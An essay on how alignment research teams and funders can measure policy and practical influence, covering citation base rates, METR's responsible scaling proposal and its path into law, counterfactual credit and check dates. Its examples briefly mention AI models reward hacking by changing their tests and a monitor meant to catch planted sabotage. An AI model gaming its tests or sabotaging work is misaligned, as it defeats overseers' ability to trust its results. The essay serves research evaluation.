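The fourth sign, a policy draft that uses the group's wording, can be the best evidence if the wording is distinctive. Almost anyone might suggest "appropriate monitoring", so finding that phrase in a draft is weak evidence of the group's influence. If the group proposes that a monitor must catch 93% of planted sabotage, and the same figure appears in the draft, coincidence is much less likely. The group should publish its proposal with a date, and an outsider should check whether anyone else suggested the figure earlier.

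The first sign of policy influence usually leaves the weakest record, because it may be only an email from an official asking for a briefing. The research group can keep the email, but a funder should give it little weight, since the agency may be seeking prestige. According to AcaWiki's summary, Weiss observed that agencies sometimes associate with well-known researchers for this reason.

### How often policy documents cite research

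Researchers can estimate a base rate for the third sign. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched the references of policy documents for 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019. The documents came from Overton, a database that held over 2.7 million of them in June 2020. The next table gives some of their results and a few percentages calculated from their counts.

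| Papers | Share with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|
| All | 3.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Review articles | 8.1% |
| Conference papers | 0.43% |
| Published in 2010 | 6.5% |
| Published in 2017 | 2.7% |
| Published in 2019 | 0.78% |

Overton, the company behind the database, points to a later study that used a different list of papers and put the overall share at 5.8%. The share ranged from 47% in development studies to 0.1% in drama and theatre.

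Much alignment research is published as computer science, often at conferences, so a typical paper probably has less than a 1% chance of a policy citation within a few years. A team that registers a forecast of 15% should be able to explain why its paper is unusual. Writing a review article might improve the chance, although reviews may be cited more often partly because they are more common in fields that officials already read.

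A team can expect a much higher citation rate when officials have requested its research. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025) followed 110 articles from a British unit that the government funds to inform policy on maternal and newborn health. Policy documents or clinical guidelines had cited 43 of them (39%). The median delay between publication and citation was about three and a half years (183 weeks). This figure leaves out articles that had not yet been cited, so the typical wait is probably longer.

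The same study shows why someone has to read the citing documents. Overton returned 188 documents, but only 115 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, translations, academic articles and errors. The most common reason for excluding a document was that it listed the unit's article as evidence its writers had decided not to use. A simple count would have included these 14 rejections as signs of influence.

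Overton also has blind spots that matter for AI. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang et al., 2026) examined its 17.5 million documents as of June 2025 and found that only 7.7% cite any research. The figure was 4.7% for government documents and 31.0% for think tank documents, which Overton also counts as policy documents. By these figures, nearly half of the documents that cite research come from outside government. The entry "a policy document will cite us" could therefore come true because a friendly think tank cited the paper, so a team that means "a government document" should write that instead.

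Documents about law and politics, which a team hoping for a new legal duty would most want to influence, were among the least likely to cite research. Two-thirds of the documents are in English, and Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. Fang and colleagues' method also misses anything without a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to articles. Alignment researchers publish a lot on blogs and their own websites, so a database search can miss some of their most influential work.

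### From a METR proposal to the law

Frontier safety policies are one example. METR set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on its website in September 2023. The post asked developers to state which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections they needed, how they would test for warning signs, whether they would pause if protections fell short, and how outsiders could hold them to these commitments.

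METR described these policies as a first step and said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It thought it "realistic to hope" that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and the tested practices and the people who had applied them would help governments write better rules. This is more specific than most theories of change in the field, though "reasonably strong" and "a few months" are too vague to score.

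Much of this later happened. In the table, "documented" covers what the published texts and METR's own account establish, and "inferred" covers the further assumptions needed to credit METR.

| Date | Event | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first policy | METR was consulting several parties about such policies | METR's advice changed what Anthropic did |
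| May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agree to publish policies | They promised the kind of document METR had proposed | The organisers took the idea from METR or from companies it had influenced |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define risk tiers | The tiers resemble the limits METR had asked for | The drafters adapted them from company policies |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers capability thresholds | Legislators would have written something different without the earlier policies |

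The first link is hard to judge from publication dates because METR had been giving private advice before it published its post. Cujobay's *Anthropic Introduces Responsible Scaling Policy for AI Systems* (2023) dates Anthropic's policy to 19 September, a week before METR's post, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had the idea first or influenced METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR introduced the concept, which is plausible but is METR's account of its own influence.

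The later links depend on similar wording. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU code, developers should define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. This is close to METR's idea of a limit, which is only useful if the model hasn't already passed it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must comply with the framework they publish, but this passage lets them choose the thresholds.

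Neither passage uses the phrase "responsible scaling". With inoculation prompting, the name was the one clear trace of the outside researchers. Here the structure spread, mostly without the name. OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", the EU code has "systemic risk tiers", and California has a "frontier AI framework". A search for METR's term would have found little, so a team should register the structure it hopes to see as well as the name.

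### What METR could have registered in 2023

Someone writing an entry in November 2023 could have predicted that three developers would publish policies with capability thresholds by the end of August 2024. METR's comparison that month covered three such policies. They could also have predicted that by the end of 2024 ten companies would promise at a government summit to publish such policies, or that by the end of 2026 some legislature would require developers to publish their thresholds. All three happened by those dates, but these examples were chosen with hindsight.

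Whether a prediction about policy influence comes true can depend on its wording. According to METR, twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of these policies had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A prediction that ten companies would publish a policy would therefore have come true, but not a prediction that ten would give conditions for halting development. The second prediction would have been the better test of METR's aims, because METR regarded a readiness to pause as a key component. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so at least eight of them had not kept their promise to publish.

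Before registering a sign of policy influence, a team should search for whether it has already occurred. For example, predicting that an official would mention responsible scaling would have been useless, because this had already happened before the entry was written. By 26 October 2023, METR's post already linked to a California state senator's press release and a speech by the UK's technology secretary, both of which discussed the idea.

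METR could also have registered a sign of harm, such as a government citing voluntary policies as a reason not to legislate. This would be symbolic use of METR's work against METR's aims, but it would count as a success if influence were measured by citations. Some readers did worry that the post seemed to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation, and METR edited it in October in response.

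The case is well known because the proposal succeeded, so it does not show how often such proposals succeed. Other groups were also proposing rules for AI in 2023.

### What the California report cited and what became law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is another possible source of California's law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. The report sets out eight principles and has more than 130 references.

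The report takes its definition of artificial general intelligence from the *International AI Safety Report* and uses a survey of 1,500 Californians to describe public opinion. It also cites research on the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Because this science is immature, Bommasani and colleagues accept historical cases and simulations as evidence alongside experiments. By the removal test for safety cases, the third citation matters most. Another definition or survey could have replaced the first two without changing the argument, but such a broad standard of evidence would be harder to justify without the third.

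Several of the report's proposals have counterparts in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. The report also supports third-party evaluation, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to undergo an outside audit.

This overlap is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't argue for or against any particular law, so nobody can treat SB 53 simply as their proposal. They also describe bills in New York and Illinois that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. California's legislators could have borrowed from those bills, the companies' own policies or the EU.

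An outsider who looks for shared words in a report and a law can credit the wrong source. For example, one of the report's eight principles and a passage in SB 53 are both about thresholds. In the report, thresholds are the cut-offs that decide which companies a rule covers, such as how much computing power a model needs or how many users it has. The passage in SB 53 is about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is closer to METR's proposal.

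The report's review process also provides an earlier sign of influence than a citation. The report lists 24 people who reviewed the draft of 18 March 2025 and has a section on what changed in response to feedback. A team could register a prediction that one of its members will be a named reviewer and that the final version will contain a specific change they requested. Being named alone would show only that somebody had asked for their opinion.

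### When nobody can predict the opening

One objection to dated forecasts for policy is that officials may ignore a problem for years and then want a proposal within weeks, because of an accident, an election or a veto. Such an opening is called a policy window. In California, Governor Newsom's veto closed one in September 2024, and his request for a report opened another the same month. A team that had registered the forecast "California will pass a frontier AI safety law by the end of 2024" would have recorded a failure nine months before SB 53 became law.

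Weiss's account of what has to happen before research solves a policy problem supports the objection. Someone must have the authority to decide, the decision must depend on information, and clear findings must reach that person while they are still deciding. The findings also can't conflict with strong political interests. A research team controls very little of this, but it can make its findings clear and have something usable ready when an official asks.

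A team can therefore register its readiness even if it can't predict the window. The monitoring group could commit to having these ready by a certain date:

- a draft requirement, with definitions, that a lawyer who works on legislation has checked;
- a two-page explanation for someone who will not read the paper;
- a named official or adviser who has agreed to take the group's call.

METR had something like the first of these in 2023, when it published sample language for each component of a good policy. The language was written for companies, but anyone who liked the idea could start from it.

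Readiness depends mostly on a group's own work, and a group can stay ready for ten years while every government ignores it, so being ready does not show that it has influence. Prepared groups plausibly do better when a policy window opens, but METR's success is poor evidence for this because nobody has compared METR with equally prepared groups that failed. Readiness is best treated as an early step in the route, followed by a conditional forecast like the one for risk reports. An example is "If the UK government opens a consultation on the oversight of AI agents by 31 December 2028, we will submit our draft requirement before it closes, and the government's reply will adopt our definition of monitoring. Probability: 10%."

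The group also has to define the window in advance, or it could explain any failure by saying that the time had never been right. A published consultation, a bill or an official call for evidence is easier to check than "political interest in AI agents". The group should also confirm each year that its contact still holds the same post, because an adviser who has left the ministry can no longer put a definition into a draft.

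## Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose a frontier developer publishes a test of the imaginary team's method against reward hacking, then trains a released model with it, and every step in the team's register entry happens on time. But one of the developer's engineers had already half finished a similar fix, and a university group was a month away from publishing another, so the model would have been about as safe if the team had never existed.

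The indicators show that the route worked as described, but not that the developer needed this particular paper. To judge whether it did, the team has to estimate when, if ever, the developer would have found a substitute, meaning anything else that solves the same problem about as well.

### Three cases

- *No substitute.* Nobody else would have solved the problem while a solution still mattered. The team can claim the method's whole benefit.
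- *A later substitute.* Somebody else would have solved it some months afterwards. The team can claim the benefit for those months.
- *A simultaneous substitute.* Somebody else solved it at about the same time. Without the team, little would have changed.

A different idea can also be a substitute. If the developer stored a coding model's tests where the model can't change them, the team's training method might become unnecessary even though nobody had duplicated it. The best evidence about substitutes comes from counts of duplicate discoveries, so it probably understates how often projects have substitutes.

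### How often scientists make the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Bell and Gray filed for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently, and argues that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", which would make a discovery by only one person the exception that needs explaining.

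When two scientists make the same discovery, either could have dropped out without the world losing it. But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. If it takes twenty people to make one success likely, a funder who pays only one of them to avoid duplication may get no discovery.

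A long list of double discoveries shows that they can happen, but measuring how common they are requires counting single discoveries too. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. For US patents, Clancy compares 1,329 disputes over who invented something first with 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

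The most detailed count of teams racing to the same result comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) looked for teams that had uploaded the same structure before either could see the other's. It found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Roughly half of these projects lost their race.

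Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had submitted a paper and to estimate the chance that a competitor would publish first. The average answer was 27%, while the rate in the database was 3%. So researchers can misjudge how crowded their field is by a factor of nine. However, the main count covers only teams that had finished their work, and leaves out anyone who heard about a rival early and changed topic. Duplicates are also easy to recognise in structural biology because a protein has one correct structure, whereas it is harder to tell whether two methods against reward hacking are the same discovery.

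Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer gave up. If the chance of that happening stays at 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody will publish the idea within twenty years is 54 to 67%. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis waited about that long for help with one problem. He had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, and after the Cold War he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

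Important ideas would probably be discovered sooner by someone else, because more people look for them. Papers on proteins that several teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy suggests that if an important idea had a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance of it remaining undiscovered for twenty years would fall to 12%. The ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

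None of these studies covers alignment research, where we might expect more duplication because many researchers read the same papers and try to fix the same published failures of the same few models. Inoculation prompting is one example, since two groups published it in the same month while Anthropic worked on its own version. But a single memorable case, like the 1922 list, is weak evidence because it leaves out the ideas that only one group had.

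### How many months the team gained

If a substitute would have arrived later, the team can turn its guess about the wait into an expected gain. Suppose the developer would use the method for 24 months before newer training techniques replaced it. A naive count gives the team credit for all 24. Suppose also that a substitute arrives at random, after six months on average, so that the chance of it arriving next month is the same however long the developer has already waited.

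The probability that no substitute has arrived after t months is then e^(−t/6). This is 37% after six months, 14% after a year and 1.8% after two years. The team makes a difference only while there is no substitute, so adding up these probabilities over the 24 months gives the expected gain:

6 × (1 − e^(−24/6)) = 6 × (1 − e^−4) ≈ 5.9 months.

This is about a quarter of the naive credit. The next table shows the result for other average waits.

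| Average wait for a substitute | Expected gain | Share of the naive credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 months | 4% |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 5.9 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 10.4 months | 43% |
| 24 months | 15.2 months | 63% |
| 48 months | 18.9 months | 79% |
| 10 years | 21.8 months | 91% |

When the wait for a substitute is short, the gain is almost equal to the wait. A team that is unsure whether to expect a substitute in three months or twelve therefore can't say whether it deserves an eighth of the credit or nearly half.

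The six-month average wait also implies an 86% chance that a substitute would appear within a year, far above anything in Clancy's review. At Clancy's 10% a year, the average wait would be about nine and a half years, and the team would deserve 90% of the naive credit. At 2 to 3% a year, it would deserve 97 to 98%. A funder who credits every project with only a quarter of its claimed impact would be much too harsh on teams working on problems nobody else had noticed. But the low rates cover only duplicates of the same idea, and a developer with an urgent problem will accept any solution that works.

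The gain in months depends much less than the share of credit on how long the method stays useful. If the method were useful for 48 months instead of 24, the expected gain would rise only from 5.9 to 6.0 months, while the share of credit would fall from 25% to 12%. Teams should report the months, since the percentage can change a lot when the naive count changes.

Two teams with the same average wait can also have very different gains. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a substitute is one month away and a 10% chance that it is 51 months away. The average wait is still six months, but the gain is capped at 24 months because the method would be obsolete by then. The expected gain is therefore only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 months.

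The formula also assumes that the substitute is as good as the team's method. If it would give only 80% of the benefit, the team's method still adds the other 20% after the substitute arrives, and the expected gain rises to about 9.5 months. But developers can't change a training method at any time. If a substitute would have appeared three weeks after the paper, in time for the same training run, the team's method made no difference to that model. The wait should therefore run from when the developer used the team's method to when it would have used the substitute, rather than between the two papers' dates.

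Most teams will not know which of the three cases applies to them, but they can give each one a probability. If the reward-hacking team thinks there is a 20% chance of no substitute within 24 months, a 50% chance of a later one with the six-month average, and a 30% chance of a simultaneous one, its expected gain is

0.2 × 24 + 0.5 × 5.9 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 7.7 months.

More than half of this comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would have solved the problem, so the team should argue for that probability most carefully.

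### When two groups succeed at once

The zero in this calculation is right for judging what happened, but it can mislead a funder deciding what to support next. Suppose two groups work on the same problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving it in time. The developer gets a solution 50% of the time with one group and 75% of the time with both, so each group adds 25 percentage points to the other's chance before the work starts. If both succeed, each looks unnecessary in hindsight, but a funder who concluded that both grants were wasted would be ignoring the protection each group provided against the other's failure.

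Merton also values duplicates because a published discovery can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, and because several independent reports are more likely to be heard and believed. This matters for indirect routes, which depend on someone paying attention. A cautious engineer might ignore one paper from an unknown group but try the method after a second group reports the same result. The first group would then have contributed, although it would be hard to estimate how many months sooner the engineer tried the method because of its paper.

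Citations are a poor guide for dividing credit. In Hill and Stein's races, a high-reputation laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a high-reputation one received only 46%. If a system card cites the more famous of two concurrent papers, the citation may be very weak evidence of which one the developer used.

### What to record before starting

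After the developer has adopted the method, everyone involved has a reason to remember its history differently. The team will recall that nobody else was close to developing it, while the developer's engineers may recall that they had nearly finished it themselves. The team can settle some of these disputes by adding a baseline record to its register entry before starting work.

An estimate of what would have happened anyway should include a dated list of the people already working on the problem and a note of how the research team searched for them. If a listed group publishes a similar method in the same month as the team, the list is evidence that the group didn't simply copy the team's work. However, the list can't include projects that no outsider has heard of. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published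 them, and AI developers can be just as secretive.

The team should also ask the developer what it would do about reward hacking in its next models if no outside method appeared. Suppose an employee says the company would pay contractors to check the tests by hand. If the company later uses the team's method and hires no contractors, the team has some evidence that its method changed the plan. But the team can't tell from the answer whether the plan would have succeeded or whether another department had a better one. As with employers, the team should record any refusal to answer, and it can publish a hash of a confidential answer.

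The team can start with the base rate at which developers solve comparable problems without the kind of help it is offering. This rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the project. Suppose the team finds twelve earlier training problems, and developers solved nine of them within two years using their own methods or somebody else's. A 75% chance of a substitute within 24 months corresponds to an average wait of about 17 months and an expected gain of 13 months. With only twelve cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%, which would put the expected gain between 18 and 8 months. The team also can't tell from the base rate whether this problem is harder than the earlier ones.

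Finally, the record needs a dated guess about the substitute, for example, "If we do not do this project, there is a 50% chance that by 31 January 2028 someone else will publish a method that reduces reward hacking at least as much for the same cost." If a team expects an average wait of six months and substitutes arrive at random, half of all waits will be shorter than about four months, so the team should choose a date about four months after its own planned publication. Recording the guess prevents the team from deciding, once the method is popular, that it had been years ahead.

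Once the team publishes, nobody can check this guess properly. As Clancy notes, people who could have made a discovery usually hear that someone has made it and work on something else. If no rival method appears in the next two years, that may be because the team's paper discouraged the people who would have developed one. The guess is easier to check if the team abandons the project and doesn't publish its idea. A funder could collect many such cases by recording a guess for every proposal it rejects, then looking up when someone else published the idea. Rejected proposals may be worse than accepted ones. Some applicants will also find money elsewhere, so the funder would have to record who did the work.

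A team asking for money has a reason to guess that others would take a long time to produce similar work. Structural biologists erred in the opposite direction by overestimating the risk of being beaten to a result, but they were describing a worry and had no grant to defend. The team could ask someone with no stake in the project to write down a separate guess.

### Which methods evaluators of research use

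A funder with hundreds of projects can compare groups instead of guessing. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research in Britain, commissioned a review of how evaluators do this. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) found 147 papers and examined 30 in depth, of which 16 evaluated real research and innovation programmes. The table gives the main methods with their level on the Maryland scale, which ranks quantitative methods from 1 to 5 by how convincingly they isolate a cause.

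| Method (level) | How it estimates the counterfactual | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial (5) | A lottery decides who gets support | Many participants and the same support for each | Research support often has to be tailored, and people drop out or switch groups |
| Regression discontinuity (4) | Compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off score | A strict cut-off and many applicants near it | The result may not apply to applicants far from the cut-off |
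| Instrumental variable (4) | Uses something that affects who gets support but has no other effect on the outcome | A factor that meets both conditions | Such factors are very hard to find |
| Difference-in-differences (3) | Compares the change in a supported group with the change in an unsupported one | Groups that would otherwise have followed similar trends | Hidden differences between the groups distort the result |
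| Synthetic control (3) | Combines several unsupported cases into one that behaved like the supported case beforehand | Good data over a long period, and comparison cases that the support did not affect | The combination may fit the past by chance |
| Qualitative comparative analysis (unranked) | Looks for combinations of conditions that occur with success | Careful coding of every case | Judgments can be biased, and results may hold only in one setting |

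Difference-in-differences was the most common method, used in ten studies. If supported firms' sales rise by £50,000 and those of similar unsupported firms rise by £30,000, the estimated effect is £20,000. Frontier Economics chose the review's 30 papers partly to cover a range of methods, so the counts don't reliably show how common each method is in general. The papers also deal more with innovation in companies than with research.

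Despite a targeted search, Frontier Economics found only one randomised trial of an innovation programme. From 2012 to 2016 a British agency used a lottery to give small firms vouchers of up to £5,000 for advice from an expert they had not worked with before. Over 6,600 firms applied and 3,100 won a voucher. Winning made firms more likely to obtain outside funding for innovation and to set up new ways of managing it. The evaluators found no long-term effect on the number of patents, trademarks or basic working products.

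Even when a programme improves leading indicators, the later results may not follow. The vouchers caused firms to gain funding and improve their management, which are early signs that a firm might innovate, but the evaluators could not find most of the later results. They suggested that the study may have been too short. The comparison group was also small, with data on 356 firms, and firms that answered the surveys differed from those that did not.

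Another British programme, Smart, gave small firms grants for research and development. Some good applicants went unfunded because the money had run out, so evaluators could compare 293 funded firms with 189 similar unfunded ones. They found little evidence of an effect in the full sample. They found strong evidence of higher employment and turnover only in an analysis that included the firms' own forecasts for the next three years. A funder of alignment research should be careful with an effect that depends on grantees' own forecasts.

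These methods can help a funder study a whole programme, but they are much less useful for a single alignment project. Anyone can read a published paper, so there may be no group of developers that is sure to be unaffected. Synthetic control would otherwise be attractive because it can work with a single supported case. Frontier Economics' *The impact of research & innovation programmes* lists it among the methods with high potential for small samples. But a combination of other developers can't show what would have happened without the paper if those developers read it too.

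A team could keep its code public and choose by lottery which developers it helps to install it, but there are too few frontier developers for this to work well. Suppose six receive help and six do not, and none of those without help adopts the method. At least five of the six with help would have to adopt it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The trial would also measure the effect of the help rather than of the research.

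Frontier Economics adds that researchers often receive money from several programmes, which makes it hard to separate the programmes' effects. Many research projects also fail while a few succeed enormously, so the average effect over a short period can be misleading. Both problems are likely to affect alignment research.

### Contribution analysis for a single project

When an experiment is impractical, evaluators can use contribution analysis. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, argues that they can obtain reasonable evidence of a programme's contribution by verifying its theory of change and paying attention to other influences. For the reward-hacking team, the six steps would be:

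1. State the question, for example whether the paper led the developer to change its training, and what else could have done so.
2. Write down the theory of change, its assumptions and the rival explanations.
3. Collect the existing evidence for each step.
4. Write the "contribution story" and look for its weakest points.
5. Search for new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if it is still weak.

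BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes these steps as a loop, in which evaluators may return to the theory of change after revising the story. A team with a register entry has already done much of the second step.

Mayne's *Making causal claims* describes the kind of causal claim used in this method: a programme makes a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. The package behind the developer's decision might include the team's paper, an engineer with a free month and an embarrassing incident in which a model cheated, where the other causes would not have been enough without the paper.

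But another package might have been ready to take its place. If the engineer would otherwise have tried the university group's method a month later, the team's paper was a necessary part of what happened but brought the result forward by only a month. Contribution analysis can therefore support the claim that the team was one of the causes in all three cases. The team still needs its baseline record to judge how much difference its work made.

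The method can also accept plausible stories too easily. The paper appeared in March, the developer cited it in May and tested a similar method in August, and so every step of the theory of change occurred. But the same events would probably have occurred if the developer had begun its own version in January and cited the paper out of courtesy. An evaluator who only checks the steps can't distinguish the two cases. Evaluators also have no settled standard for the method. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* describes uncertainty about which claims the method supports and how to assess its quality.

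One safeguard is to test rival explanations as thoroughly as the team's own. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* recommends that evaluators gather evidence about other influences too. The team could pay an outsider to research and write the best possible case that the developer would have done the same without the paper. Befani and Mayne add process tracing to contribution analysis, so that evaluators weigh each piece of evidence against the rival explanation.

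For the March paper, the date of the developer's first internal test would be much more informative than the citation, but only the developer can supply that date. Copied mistakes would be even more informative, because if the developer's code contains the same odd rounding error as the team's, its engineers almost certainly started from the team's code.

The final claim should match the strength of the evidence. Given the rounding error and no sign of earlier work at the company, the team could write that the developer built on the team's method and that this probably brought the fix forward by some months. If the first internal test took place in January, the team should drop the claim that its paper started the work, though the paper may still have improved the version the developer released.

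## Setting check dates and reading an indicator that has not appeared

The imaginary monitoring group publishes its paper in January, and in July its funder looks for a system card that mentions the monitor and finds none. If a developer normally needs a year to test a monitor and write about it, the funder has learned very little and would be wrong to end the grant. If the funder waits five years instead, it will have a much better answer, but too late to guide the several renewal decisions it will already have made.

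To choose a date in between, the group needs to know how long such a sign usually takes to appear. Alignment research offers only a few cases, such as the four months between the papers on inoculation prompting and the first risk report that mentioned it. Medical researchers have been studying delays for much longer.

### The 17 years from research to practice

People in health policy often say that research takes 17 years on average to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that had measured such delays. The papers use very different start and end points, as this selection shows.

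| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Conference abstract on a cancer drug | Full publication | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| First clinical tests of a US drug | Marketing approval | About 7.5 |
| Publication | UK clinical guideline | Median 8, range 0 to 49 |
| First description of a treatment | Highly cited paper about it | Median 24, middle half 14 to 44 |
| Research that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | Mean 28, range 11 to 67 |

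Some researchers followed projects from their approval. Others started with a treatment in use and traced its origins, which leaves out research that led nowhere. Only one study took use in practice as its endpoint. Much of this literature relies on publication dates because they are the easiest to find.

Three estimates of 17 years measured different things. Balas and Boren added up estimates for successive stages, one of which was a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range, Morris and colleagues put the total at 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. Those generations spanned 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. For Wratschko, 17 years was the upper limit of the time between discovering a drug and selling it. The agreement may be a coincidence. Morris and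 colleagues also suggest that citation indexes and people's memories may not reach back far enough to capture the longest delays, which would move different averages towards the same upper limit.

Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. Evidence for clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks took six years to lead to a standard recommendation, while doctors widely used another heart drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Presentation may also affect how quickly a paper is cited. Papers that introduced new statistical techniques to medicine took four to six years to collect 25 citations, whereas an article explaining a technique could collect 500 in the same time. An alignment team that plans to write a tutorial could therefore justify an earlier check date.

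Urgency can also shorten a lag. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how the lag between research and application could fall from 17 years to 17 months or less. The first vaccines reached the public about a year after scientists identified the virus, but some of the technology was decades old, so the length of the lag again depends on the starting date one chooses.

A register entry needs the usual time between the team's own starting point and indicator, and some idea of how much that time varies. It also helps to know which step is slow. According to *How long does biomedical research take*, researchers have paid little attention to where in the process delays are most likely. If a developer starts a major training run only twice a year, much of the delay may come from waiting for the next run, and a better paper won't shorten that wait.

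### How public funders handle late results

*What methods work for evaluating the impact of public investments in RD&I* (Rosemberg, Obando and El-Rayyes, 2024), written for the UK's science department, reviewed 107 evaluations of research and innovation programmes. It notes that effects can take a decade or more to appear, and that official business statistics lag by another year or two. Yet most evaluators did their work just after a programme ended, and most measured intermediate outcomes instead of final effects.

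One remedy Rosemberg and colleagues describe is to take leading indicators from the programme's theory of change. Evaluators can then ask whether the programme has got as far as it should have by now. They also suggest evaluating in phases, with an interim check in time for funding decisions and a second check one or two years after the projects end. They accept that neither approach fully solves the problem, because research doesn't proceed in a straight line from early signs to later effects.

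One of their cases is the Energy Entrepreneurs Fund, which helps small British firms develop low-carbon technology. The fund aims for products to be ready for the market within four years of a grant ending, so its main benefits would come after the evaluation. The evaluators therefore used each company's valuation as a lead indicator of its future profits. But valuations predict profits well only if markets are efficient, and the case for the fund assumes that they aren't.

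An alignment funder could make the same mistake. If it supports a neglected agenda because it thinks developers overlook good ideas of that kind, it shouldn't use developers' early interest to judge whether the ideas are good.

The European Union set dates in advance for checking the indicators of Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The programme has 27 indicators arranged in nine "key impact pathways", each with short-, medium- and long-term indicators. The examples in the table come from the economic growth pathway, as Ronnlund of the European Commission presents it.

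| Term | What the indicators cover | Earliest reporting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | What projects produce | 1 year after the programme starts | Number of innovative products, processes or methods |
| Medium | How others use and spread it | 3 years | Patents and other intellectual property rights awarded |
| Long | Wider effects on science, the economy and society | 5 years, but mostly after 2030 | Growth of the funded companies |

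Under this schedule, nobody should expect growth figures in the second year. But its years are counted from the start of the whole programme, and most projects run for three or four years, so few can have medium-term results by year three. A single team should count from the day others can first use its work. The short-term indicators are also unsuitable for an indirect route, because they measure what the team made, not what others did with it.

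### Reading silence after 6, 12 and 24 months

The reward-hacking team can now set a date for indicator B, a developer's published test of its method. The team still gives the route a 10% chance of working. Suppose that B eventually appears for every working route, after a median of 12 months, and never appears for a failed one. Suppose also that B arrives at random, as the substitutes did in the earlier example, so that the waiting time is exponential. The chance that a working route has not shown B after t months is then 2^(−t/12), and the probability that the route works, given that B has not appeared, is

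0.1 × 2^(−t/12) / (0.1 × 2^(−t/12) + 0.9).

| Time of check | Working routes that have not shown B | Probability that the route works if B is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 7.3% |
| 12 months | 50% | 5.3% |
| 24 months | 25% | 2.7% |
| 36 months | 12.5% | 1.4% |

A funder who treated the indicator's absence at six months as failure would reject 71% of the projects that were going to succeed. The funder in the earlier example, who stops when the probability falls below 5%, would wait about 13 months.

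The figures depend on how the delays are distributed, so a team can't work them out from the median alone. A developer has to read the paper, run the test and write it up, so B probably can't appear in the first few months. Suppose B takes at least six months, and appears within another six for half of the working routes. The median is still 12 months, but B's absence at six months now leaves the probability at 10%, and its absence at 24 months lowers the probability to 1.4% instead of 2.7%.

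A sign that appears late is also weaker evidence than an early one if failed routes sometimes produce it too. In the original example, 5% of failed routes showed B within 12 months. If they continue to produce it at the same rate, B is 10 times as likely to first appear in the first year for a working route as for a failed one. The ratio falls to about 5 in the second year and 3 in the third, because most working routes have shown B by then. If B first appears in the third year, it should raise the probability that the route works from the original 10% to about 24%, compared with 53% if it appears in the first year. The entry should therefore include a date after which B no longer counts.

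### Late and never

An observation is censored if the observer stops watching before the event happens. If B hasn't appeared by the 12-month check, the team knows only that the wait is longer than 12 months. The forecast for that date has still failed, but an estimate of how long such signs take to appear has to include the censored cases.

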